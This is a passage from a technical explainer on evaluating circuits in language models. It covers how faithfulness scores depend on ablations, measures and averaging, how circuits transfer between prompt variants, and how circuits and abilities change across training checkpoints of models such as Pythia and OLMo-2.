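| Ablate at every position, whatever positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher with each increase |

The version closest to the original hypothesis keeps only the listed edges at the listed positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. The extra connections kept in the original test must on balance have lowered the logit difference, bringing the score closer to 100%.

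Makou and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction in 2026. They tested the edges shared by their copying circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the selected edges, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

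The two results are compatible, because unlisted edges can carry information that helps or hurts performance on the task. In both cases, the more lenient test made the circuit look closer to the model than the listed edges alone justify. Researchers who claim that a circuit consists of a particular set of edges therefore need to ablate edges, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

A plausible explanation for the effect of the averaging set is that an average over a few sentences still contains traces of their particular names, which can push the model towards wrong answers. With more sentences, these traces cancel out. Inserting activations from a single sentence, which amounts to averaging over one, gave lower scores than inserting averages.

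The inserted values mattered even more for a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When the values came from another prompt, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, because that prompt always named a player of a different sport and so supplied a specific wrong answer. Ablating the whole model with averages gives an accuracy of about 33%, which is chance. The researchers who found this circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute their findings.

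The edges of the Python documentation circuit scored much higher with averages than with activations from single prompts. Distinguishing between token positions lowered the scores, which suggests that the model does substantial computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

### Circuits on other prompts

The indirect object sentences come in two name orders. The repeated name comes first in the drink sentence ("John and Mary … John") and second in the other version ("Mary and John … John"). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit consistently scored higher when the repeated name came first, so its overall score depends on the proportion of sentences in each order.

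Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, went further by finding a separate circuit for each order and scoring it on both. They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness from the empty circuit on 200 new prompts, using the logit difference. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found with | Faithfulness, repeated name first | Faithfulness, repeated name second |
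|---|---|---|
| Repeated name first | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Repeated name second | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The first circuit scores 0.30 lower on the other order than on its own, but only 0.04 lower than the circuit found on that order, which scores 0.59 there. Most of the drop is therefore not a failure to transfer. In the other direction, the transferred circuit scores 0.33 lower than the circuit found on the target order. For this reason, Rai and colleagues always compare a transferred circuit with the one found on the target prompts.

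The gap between the name orders also depends on the model and on how researchers find the circuit. When they scored edges in GPT-2 small by real patching instead of EAP-IG, the circuit found on prompts that put the repeated name first reached 0.94 on that order and 0.93 on the other. In Llama-3.1 8B, circuits found with EAP-IG on either order did about equally well on both.

The full experiment covers three models and four tasks, with 32 variants that differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. To allow for chance, Rai and colleagues resampled each set of test prompts twice, recomputed the faithfulness of the same circuit on both samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. They set the noise level at the 95th percentile of the resulting differences, which was typically 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall in faithfulness exceeded the higher of the two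 variants' noise levels.

Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Four of those seven were on the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, for example, a circuit found on ordinary names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y", compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on those sentences. On ordinary names, the "Person X" and "Person Y" circuit had a faithfulness of 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found on ordinary names.

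Rai and colleagues treat failure to transfer in both directions as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants. One-way failures are weaker evidence, since one circuit may include more of a shared mechanism than the other. All these comparisons use circuits with 5% of the edges, and larger circuits might transfer better.

High faithfulness on a mixed set of prompts doesn't show that a single mechanism handles them all. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on the box task scored 0.60 there and 0.12 on addition. A third circuit, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither,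 so it mostly combined the other two circuits. Two of nine task pairs didn't show this effect with plain edge attribution patching (EAP).

### Averages and single prompts

As with patching effects, averaging before dividing can give a different result from dividing first. Wang and colleagues averaged first. With mᵢ for the full model's logit difference on prompt i and cᵢ for the circuit's, the two versions are

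ratio of means = Σ cᵢ / Σ mᵢ

mean of ratios = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ / mᵢ)

Suppose the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The model averages 2.25 and the circuit 2, so the ratio of means is 89%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, so the mean of ratios is 137.5%. The same scores therefore put the circuit either slightly below the model or well above it, depending on the method. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the real circuit when they averaged the percentages.

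The ratio of means is a weighted average of the percentages, with each prompt weighted by the model's logit difference. The first prompt in the example therefore counts eight times as much as the second. This weighting makes the score more stable, but the prompts on which the model is most confident can dominate it. Both methods give 100% if the circuit matches the model on every prompt, so a large difference between them is a sign that the circuit doesn't match the model on some prompts.

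Errors can also cancel in either average, as they can in an average loss. In the example, the circuit is 1 logit too low on the first prompt and 0.5 too high on the second, so its average differs from the full model's by only 0.25, although the average absolute error per prompt is 0.75. Reporting the average absolute error in logits would avoid both the cancellation and the division.

The percentages for single prompts vary widely. In the indirect object circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes occur when the denominator, the model's logit difference, is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%. The sign can also mislead, because if the model wrongly prefers "John" by 0.5 and the circuit correctly prefers "Mary" by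 1, the score is −200%.

However, a few extreme values barely affect the range of the middle half, so the circuit also mismatches the model on more ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

Small denominators can also distort averages over many prompts, such as early in training, when a model barely prefers the right answer. Rai and colleagues dropped one pair of variants for this reason. On a version of the box task with coloured boxes, the empty circuit in Qwen2.5 7B did almost as well as the full model. The noise level was about 122 percentage points, so no shortfall could have counted as a failure.

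### A model with a known algorithm

With a trained model, it is hard to tell whether a change in score comes from a flaw in the circuit or in the test. Miller and colleagues therefore used compiled models, which are tiny transformers. A compiler called Tracr sets their weights directly from a short program. Researchers know the program, so they can work out what every edge does.

One of these models reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers, and its only active attention head is in the second. An edge runs directly from the input to this head, and the head uses only the edge's information about each letter's position.

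Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions, so the edge is necessary by that test. Inserting the activation from another list of the same length changes the letters but not the positions, so the output stays the same and the edge appears unnecessary. Both results are correct, but the first ablation tests working out the positions as part of the task, while the second holds them fixed.

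Conmy and colleagues had used this model and another compiled model to test ACDC and two other methods. Their reference circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three methods searched by substituting activations from other prompts, or by approximating that substitution. None fully recovered the reference circuits. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to contain the edges needed under substitution, all three methods recovered them perfectly. They had also changed the two methods other than ACDC to rate edges instead of components, so the new reference may explain only part of those two methods' improvement.

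Some researchers conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine the best circuit unless the ablation and the measure are also specified. This also affects tests that compare automated methods with hand-made circuits, because a method can lose points for omitting an edge that its own ablation makes unnecessary.

For the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues suggest replacing outputs with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and with averages over the task's sentences if it should take that decision as given. In the toy model, the choice of measure also matters. Its name-boosting head adds 3 to the logits of both names. If it does so in every sentence that calls for a name, then, ignoring normalisation, replacing its output with the average over such sentences changes nothing. Setting its output to zero lowers "Mary" from 5 to 2 and "John"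 from 2 to −1, which leaves the logit difference at 3 but gives a KL divergence of 0.81 from the clean run. The method therefore identifies the head as part of the circuit only when it combines zeros with KL divergence.

The dataset used to compute the averages matters for the same reason. Averages over ordinary text, where the next word usually isn't a name, would remove much of the information that averages over the task's sentences preserve.

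### Should a good circuit pass every test?

There is some reason to expect a circuit that really explains the behaviour to pass under every reasonable measure and ablation. If nothing outside the circuit affected the output, the values an experimenter inserted there wouldn't matter, and the circuit would match the model every time. A circuit that passes only one test may owe its score to the peculiarities of that test.

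Requiring a circuit to pass every faithfulness test is too strict when the tests measure different things. The compiled model's circuit passes with both ablations only if it includes the edge that carries positions, but a researcher who takes positions as given has no reason to include that edge. Similarly, a circuit for the indirect object task that had to survive every ablation and match the whole output would also need the machinery for recognising English text, so it would be faithful but would no longer be an explanation of how the model chooses between two names.

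It is reasonable to expect a faithfulness score to stay stable under choices that leave the question unchanged, such as the number of sentences averaged over or the order of averaging. The score should also be stable across the two name orders, because Wang and colleagues meant their indirect object circuit to cover both. The circuit's score changed noticeably with all three, which counts against it more than sensitivity to whether activations are replaced with zeros or averages would.

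In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) checked how well one kind of result holds up across ablations. They gave Pythia-410M a string of 200 symbols, with either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is right. They measured how much the logit difference between the two words changed with the counts, and looked for up to 12 attention heads that caused the change.

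They score each set of heads in two ways. The first score is the share of the effect that disappears when they ablate the heads. The second is how closely they can reproduce the effect by patching in the heads' activations from prompts with the opposite counts. Both have a maximum of 1, and a set passes if it scores at least 0.85 on the first and 0.70 on the second.

For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they then fixed the set of heads and repeated the test with eight combinations of ablation and patching. The inserted values included zeros, averages, activations from single prompts and random values with a matching mean and covariance. The table gives the lowest score across the eight combinations:

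| Order of symbols | Lowest share removed | Lowest match from patching |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every set of heads had a substantial effect under every combination, so the finding that these heads matter is robust. However, none of the four sets reached the pass mark of 0.85 on the first score in all eight tests, so a claim that a set passes is not robust. The experiment also leaves the rest of the model running, so it doesn't show whether the heads would be sufficient on their own.

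Changing the two answer words mattered more. Li and colleagues kept the heads fixed and measured the logit difference for 256 random pairs of words under each of the four orders. Only 6% of these 1,024 tests met both thresholds. In a separate comparison, heads selected with "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect for "yes" and "no". They removed only 38% for "cat" and "dog", whereas heads selected for that pair removed 64%. Some of the original heads therefore seem to affect particular answer words rather than the model's general response to the counts.

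Comparing ablations is informative only if the model still works under each one. Makou and colleagues grouped words by frequency and asked whether edges found with only one group helped mainly with that group. When they ablated using activations from corrupted prompts, adding these edges to a shared core raised accuracy by about 0.02 to 0.03 more on the edges' own group than on the others. When they ablated with zeros instead, the difference almost disappeared, and they concluded that the original ablation had produced it.

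That conclusion is doubtful for the three largest models. With zeros, the added edges raised accuracy by less than 0.01 on every group, so there was little benefit to compare. With averages, the advantage on the edges' own group was larger than before, at 0.05 to 0.07, but not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't settle whether the small advantage is real.

### What a study should report

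Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe the ablation precisely and to match the test to the claim. A circuit defined at particular token positions, for example, needs a test at those positions. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a broader set of checks in CircuitKIT. The toolkit reports six results instead of a single faithfulness score, plus an optional seventh:

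| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Does the behaviour survive if everything else gets corrupted activations? | Faithfulness |
| Ablation | Does it survive if everything else gets zeros or averages? | One faithfulness score per ablation |
| Stability | Does a new sample of prompts give the same circuit? | Overlap and rank correlation |
| Robustness | Does the score hold with rewording, distracting sentences or other corruptions? | One ratio per variation |
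| Baselines | Does the circuit beat others of equal size, chosen at random or by weight size? | Ratio and z-score |
| Generalisation | Does the circuit work on a related task? | Ratio between the tasks |
| Intervention reliability (optional) | Does changing the model through the circuit have the same effect after a new search? | Index from 0 to 1 |

Seth and colleagues justify the panel by citing the 2024 re-test as evidence that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The re-test shows that the scores of given circuits change a great deal with the ablation, which is reason enough to report more than one score, but it doesn't show that the ranking reverses.

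CircuitKIT keeps negative scores by default, because a negative score means the circuit did worse than the corrupted baseline. If the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal or in the wrong order, it marks the result as invalid instead of printing a huge or meaningless percentage.

A low score on some of these checks doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has failed. By default, the generalisation check divides the circuit's raw score on the second task by its raw score on the first. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on the first task and 2 on the second, a circuit that matches it exactly on both gets a ratio of 0.67. Seth and colleagues offer a version based on normalised faithfulness, which would give 1. Stability can also be low when circuits perform well. When Makou and colleagues extracted circuits three times from the same frequency group in their largest model, only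 21% to 27% of the edges appeared every time. Yet across all their models, circuits did almost equally well on the prompts from another extraction, with an accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.

The panel varies the ablation and the prompts but uses one measure throughout, the logit difference by default. Researchers who rely on the panel should add a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, such as KL divergence, or state that their claim concerns only the choice between two answers. They should also give the average scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit in the measure's own units, so that readers can convert one faithfulness formula into another. If the ablation uses averages, they should name the dataset used to compute them and give its size. Reporting separate results for each prompt template, and the quartiles and worst cases over single prompts, would show whether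 a good average hides large mismatches.

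## Comparing training checkpoints

Developers often save checkpoints, copies of a model from partway through training. Researchers can search each checkpoint for a circuit to find out when a behaviour appears and whether the model keeps producing it in the same way. Every measure is harder to use when comparing checkpoints, because early ones can't do the task at all and late ones may do it almost perfectly.

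Suppose the toy model's clean logits for the two names both start at 1 and rise in even steps over training to 5 and 2, while the third token's logit stays at 3.

| Checkpoint | Mary | John | Right? | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 0.11 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | no | 0.75 | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | tie | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
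| 4 | 4 | 1.75 | yes | 2.25 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | yes | 3 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

The logit difference grows by the same amount at every step. Accuracy stays at zero until "Mary" scores higher than the third token, and then it jumps. If the experimenter compares only the two names, the answer is already right at checkpoint 2. The loss falls fastest at the start, and the probability rises fastest in the middle. When a model "learns" a task therefore depends partly on the measure.

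### Small denominators early in training

A faithfulness score divides by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, which is close to zero early in training. If the logit difference is 0.1 for the full model, 0.15 for the circuit and 0 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is 150%. If the full model's logit difference is 3 at the final checkpoint, a circuit that overshoots by the same 0.05 has a faithfulness of only 102%.

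Sampling error can easily exceed such a small score. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 70 prompts has a standard error of 0.12, which is more than the early model's score. In a search for the smallest circuit that recovers 80% of the model's score, a circuit would need to score only 0.08, and many unrelated sets of edges could do that by chance.

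KL divergence has the opposite problem. If an early checkpoint gives the three tokens logits of 3.05, 2.95 and 3, an empty circuit that gives them equal logits has a divergence of less than 0.001 from the model. At the final checkpoint, the same empty circuit would have a divergence of 0.57. An empty circuit can therefore meet a fixed limit on KL divergence at the start of training and exceed it at the end.

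Small denominators also affect measures inside the model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) scored attention heads by dividing their attention to a target position by a baseline attention level. In the earliest checkpoints of one model, the baseline was too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, so the ratio was undefined until Xu switched to 32-bit numbers.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting the raw scores at every checkpoint, and the ratio only at checkpoints where the gap in its denominator is clearly larger than that gap's sampling error.

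### Circuits in the Pythia models

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia, a suite of open models released with their intermediate checkpoints. Each model has 154 checkpoints, with 11 from the first 512 training steps and the other 143 spaced 1,000 steps apart. Each step uses 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run covers about 300 billion. The researchers measured behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and searched for circuits at every checkpoint in those with up to 2.8 billion.

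They used four tasks:

| Task | What the model should prefer | Measure | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "Mary" over "John" | Logit difference | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "he" over "she" after a sentence about Paul | Logit difference | 70 |
| Years | End years later than the start year | Probability difference | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Plural verbs after "The keys on the cabinet" | Probability difference | 200 |

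The last two tasks have several right answers, so performance on them is measured by probability difference. At each checkpoint, the researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG and ranked them by the absolute value of their scores. They then searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

By the end of training, all the models except the smallest had reached about the same score on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the indirect object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks followed a similar pattern, so this limit on learning speed doesn't seem to depend on the choice of measure.

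To find out what determines the pace of learning, Tigges and colleagues studied name movers and three other types of attention head. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B … A" they raise the logit of "B". Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Copy suppression heads lower the logits of earlier tokens that the model is already likely to repeat. In GPT-2 small, these heads hurt performance on the indirect object task, but in Pythia they help, because they mainly lower the logit of the repeated, wrong name.

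In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to complete years followed immediately. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the indirect object task. That range covers only three or four checkpoints, so the order of events within it is uncertain.

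Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, weakened near the end of training as head 11.0 took over, but performance stayed stable.

This raised the question of whether the model still solved the task in the same way. Tigges and colleagues tested this for the indirect object task with path patching, which measures one component's effect on the output through chosen later components. They calculated three percentages at each checkpoint:

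- how much of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference comes from name movers and copy suppression heads
- how much of the effect on the name movers comes from heads that steer them away from the repeated name
- how much of the effect on those steering heads comes from heads that detect repetition

The percentages were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. None of the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters showed a dramatic shift after the circuit had formed. The algorithm was also similar across sizes, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of repetition-detecting head that the others used.

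The components in each circuit were less stable. Larger models tended to keep more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next, but the pronoun circuits changed substantially even late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and average number of components was 0.90 for the years task, 0.72 for the indirect object and agreement tasks, and 0.60 for the pronoun task.

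### What the measures do to these findings

The 80% target is not equally strict on all four tasks. In the clean toy run, the logit difference is 3 and the probability difference is 0.80. Suppose a circuit lowers the logit for "Mary" and raises the logit for "John" by equal amounts. It needs a logit difference of 2.4 to keep 80% of the model's logit difference, but only 2.0, or 67% of the model's, to keep 80% of the probability difference.

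The discrepancy grows as the model becomes more confident. If the full model had a logit difference of 6 instead, with logits of 6.5 and 0.5 for the two names, a circuit could meet the probability target with 46% of that difference. On the year and verb tasks, circuits at later checkpoints may therefore meet the target with a smaller share of the model's preference, even if the mechanism stays the same. This makes circuit sizes hard to compare between the two pairs of tasks, and to some extent between checkpoints on the same task.

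On the task with years, the probability difference also combines learning that a two-digit number comes next with learning which numbers are valid. Suppose an early checkpoint gives all two-digit endings a total probability of 1%, with nine tenths of it on valid years. The probability difference is 0.008. If a later checkpoint gives them 95% in the same proportions, the difference is 0.76. The log ratio of valid to invalid years is 2.2 in both cases. The model has learned that a number comes next, but its knowledge of which numbers are valid hasn't changed. The reported point in training at which this ability appears may therefore partly reflect when the model learned the format.

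Tigges and colleagues call circuits from checkpoints with poor performance "generally not meaningful", but their curves for each type of head add up scores only over heads in the circuit found at that checkpoint. A head that already copied names at an early checkpoint would be missing from the curve if the search did not find it. Some of the agreement between when heads appear and when abilities appear may therefore come from the method.

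The tests of the algorithm start only once every type of head is present, which avoids unreliable early circuits. They support the claim that the algorithm remains stable after it has formed, but they can't show how it formed or whether the model used a different method before. The correlations with model size, however, average over all checkpoints. The early ones make up only about a tenth of the total, so they probably don't account for the whole trend, but the weaker correlations are uncertain because there are so few model sizes.

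Xu's study supports the reported timing of induction heads without relying on circuits. It tested every head in three models with about a billion active parameters, at up to ten checkpoints each. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the token that should come next was at least 50 times the level expected from uniform attention. In the main series for Pythia 1B, no head qualified at 1.1 billion training tokens, but the strongest reached 172 times the uniform level at 6.3 billion. A separate calibration found a head at 125 times that level at 2.1 billion tokens, close to the point in training that Tigges and colleagues gave.

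Xu also found considerable turnover among induction heads. The set at the first checkpoint where any appeared had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set. In one model, the two strongest early heads fell from over 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less.

A head can keep contributing to a behaviour after it loses its attention pattern. Xu ablated groups of these heads. Those that had turned into duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, still contributed to induction, but those that had come to attend mostly to the first token no longer did. Tigges and colleagues also classified heads by their behaviour, so some heads that seemed to leave their circuits may have kept a supporting role.

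### When accuracy is near chance

Li and Subramani analysed ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B in 2026, from a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. Eight come from the main phase of training. The other two each follow a short extra phase, with 51 billion tokens of curated data and a falling learning rate. To test how much the model needs a circuit, they used the score

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

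The random components match the circuit in number and type, so the score excludes damage that any removal of that size would cause.

For most of training, this score was hard to interpret because the model was near chance on addition, science questions and a task about the colours of objects. Before the extra phase, accuracy on addition was about 2%. With 200 prompts, the number used in the main experiments, that would be about four correct answers, so changing one answer would shift necessity by 0.25.

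Accuracy then jumped during the extra phase, to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on colours. Li and Subramani think this probably happened because the curated data resembled the tasks. The jump coincided with a change in the training data, so it is weak evidence on whether abilities appear suddenly when training conditions stay constant.

The random control caused problems even where accuracy was high. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 attention heads and MLP blocks, so removing a few at random can do a lot of damage. On the colour task after the extra phase, removing a circuit with 30% of the components lowered accuracy to between 28% and 30%, while removing the same number of random components lowered it to between 38% and 63%. At 10%, removing random components did as much damage as removing the circuit.

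The indirect object task gave the clearest results. The necessity of its larger circuit was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main phase, then fell to between 9% and 13%. This score depends on how much more harmful it is to remove the circuit than to remove random components, so the drop could mean that the model relied less on the circuit or that removing random components had become more harmful.

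Li and Subramani also measured how consistent the circuits were across prompts, using the share of each prompt's circuit that recurred in at least 95% of the prompts' circuits. This measure doesn't depend on accuracy. It was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and later fell. But a model that can't yet add has no circuit for adding correctly, so the early consistency on the addition task probably reflects general text processing.

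A continuous measure would have helped in some cases. On addition, the log probability of the correct sum could rise long before that sum became the model's top answer. But when the model has no knowledge relevant to a question, no measure of its output would reveal a circuit for answering it.

### Margins for in-context learning

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) relied mainly on a continuous score to compare checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 7B. They gave the models sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. The score, which they call the margin, is the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. For single-token labels, this is the logit difference.

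They tested six checkpoints of the 1B model and five of the 7B model, with 30 prompts of each kind at each checkpoint. In one kind of prompt, two labels each appeared twice. In the other, four labels each appeared once. Three abilities appeared in the same order in both models, though the smaller one never acquired the last:

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint (42 billion) |
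| Usually giving no label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Matching a label to the sentence's class | Never appears | Present by 630 billion tokens |

They used the margin to estimate when the last ability appeared during training. In the 1B model, the margin on prompts without repeated labels ranged from −3.5 to −0.5 across checkpoints. Accuracy would largely hide how strongly the model preferred the wrong label. In the 7B model, the margin was +0.86 at 630 billion tokens, and accuracy was 67%. With 30 prompts, the 95% interval for that accuracy is roughly 50% to 84%, so it is only modest evidence that the model performed above chance.

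The second ability was dated using a discrete measure, the share of prompts for which the model's top answer was a label. In the 1B model, this share fell from 60% to 13% between two checkpoints. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but the checkpoints are more than 500 billion tokens apart, so a gradual fall in the labels' logits could have produced it.

Gao and Gao also found that the same kind of intervention can have opposite effects at different checkpoints. Ablating heads that detect repeated tokens made the early 7B model more likely to give a label when none had repeated, but made the fully trained 7B model less likely to do so. A ranking by signed score at one checkpoint may therefore not apply at another. Gao and Gao also tested Pythia-1.4B at six checkpoints, but it performed at chance on the task at all of them, so the results gave no evidence about the order.

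### Are sudden abilities artefacts?

Similar problems had already caused a dispute over emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps result from the choice of measure. Their argument was about model size, but it applies equally to checkpoints.

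One source of artificial jumps is the threshold in accuracy, as in the toy example. Another is a requirement to get a long answer exactly right. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with an independent probability of p, then

probability of an exact match = pᵏ

For an answer of ten tokens, raising the probability p of each correct token from 0.5 to 0.8 increases exact matches from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it to 0.95 increases them to 60%. The second step looks much larger when measured by exact matches, but it raises the average log probability per token by only 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the first.

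Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether continuous measures remove such jumps. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, evaluated checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, and plotted performance against training loss. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four datasets, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

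For the exam questions, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Both measures showed a turning point at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score had also improved before that point, but only from higher (worse) values towards 0.75. A model that always gave option A a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each would average 1.02 if the right answers were spread evenly. It could improve to 0.75 by giving all four options equal probability, without learning anything about the questions. A continuous measure can therefore improve without any gain in the relevant ability.

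The threshold in accuracy can't explain the flat stretch in the probability of the right option. A floor near zero can't either, since 0.25 is well within the range where probability responds to changes in the logits. Du and colleagues' results show that a later ability may not be detectable from earlier checkpoints. But performance climbed gradually after the turning point, so the results don't show that the ability arrives all at once.

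In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence of real jumps. They trained many copies of the same model with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

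The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. This is a demanding test, and averaging over tokens might have separated the groups less sharply. However, they used ordinary loss in a second experiment, in which they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and continued training on a mixture that included 10% exam questions. The loss on exam questions again formed separate groups, while the training loss did not. The copies with almost zero accuracy had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this split, at least, concerns the format more than knowledge of the subjects.

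Averaging over seeds can hide such jumps. Suppose successful copies have a loss of 0.2 and the others have a loss of 2. If the share of successful copies rises from 30% to 50%, the average falls smoothly from 1.46 to 1.10, although no single copy has a loss near either value. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the probability of acquiring an ability can change gradually even when individual models either have it or don't.

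These findings come from comparing the end results of training runs across seeds, model sizes and data mixtures, not from following abilities from checkpoint to checkpoint, so they don't show how abruptly a single model learns. They do suggest caution about the Pythia and OLMo-2 results, because an ability that appears at one point in training may appear at a different point in another run of the same model.

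### Progress measures

Research on grokking shows how gradual changes inside a model can produce a sudden change in its output. In grokking, a model fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later, after a fairly abrupt improvement. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112.

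They worked out the trained model's algorithm. It represents the inputs a and b as waves at a few key frequencies and combines them so that the logit of each possible answer c is approximately

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over the key frequencies k, each with strength αₖ. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Other answers may score highly at one frequency, but not at every one.

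With this knowledge, the researchers could measure the algorithm separately at earlier checkpoints:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the model stops relying on memorised answers.

Restricted loss resembles a test of faithfulness, and excluded loss a test of completeness.

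The model first memorised the training examples. Over thousands of further passes through the data, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose. Loss on new examples stayed high until weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed most of what the model had memorised, and then it fell sharply. As a simplified example, a general mechanism might already favour "Mary" by 3 logits while memorised associations favour "John" by 4. The model would wrongly answer "John" until those associations weakened, even though the mechanism was complete.

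Replacing accuracy with loss on new examples would not have revealed the early progress, even though loss is a continuous measure. The researchers had to measure the mechanism, which required knowing the final algorithm, including the key frequencies they identified in the trained model. Researchers can use such progress measures to explain a jump afterwards, but can't easily use them to predict an ability whose mechanism nobody yet understands.

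The percentages that Tigges and colleagues calculated for the indirect object task are a partial equivalent in language models, but they cover only the period after the circuit has formed. Xu tested an earlier signal that doesn't require a known algorithm, an estimate of how many independent directions a head's output varies in across 2,000 prompts. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, well before the head's attention showed the induction pattern. It then fell to 13 before rising to 48. Heads with other functions showed similar increases, so the signal may indicate that a head is specialising, but not what the head will do.

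## Comparing different models

Checkpoints of one model share a vocabulary and a set of components, but different models may split words into different tokens, have different numbers of heads and produce logits on different scales. Comparing a score across models can therefore be misleading, even if the score ranks components well within one model.

### Shifting and rescaling the logits

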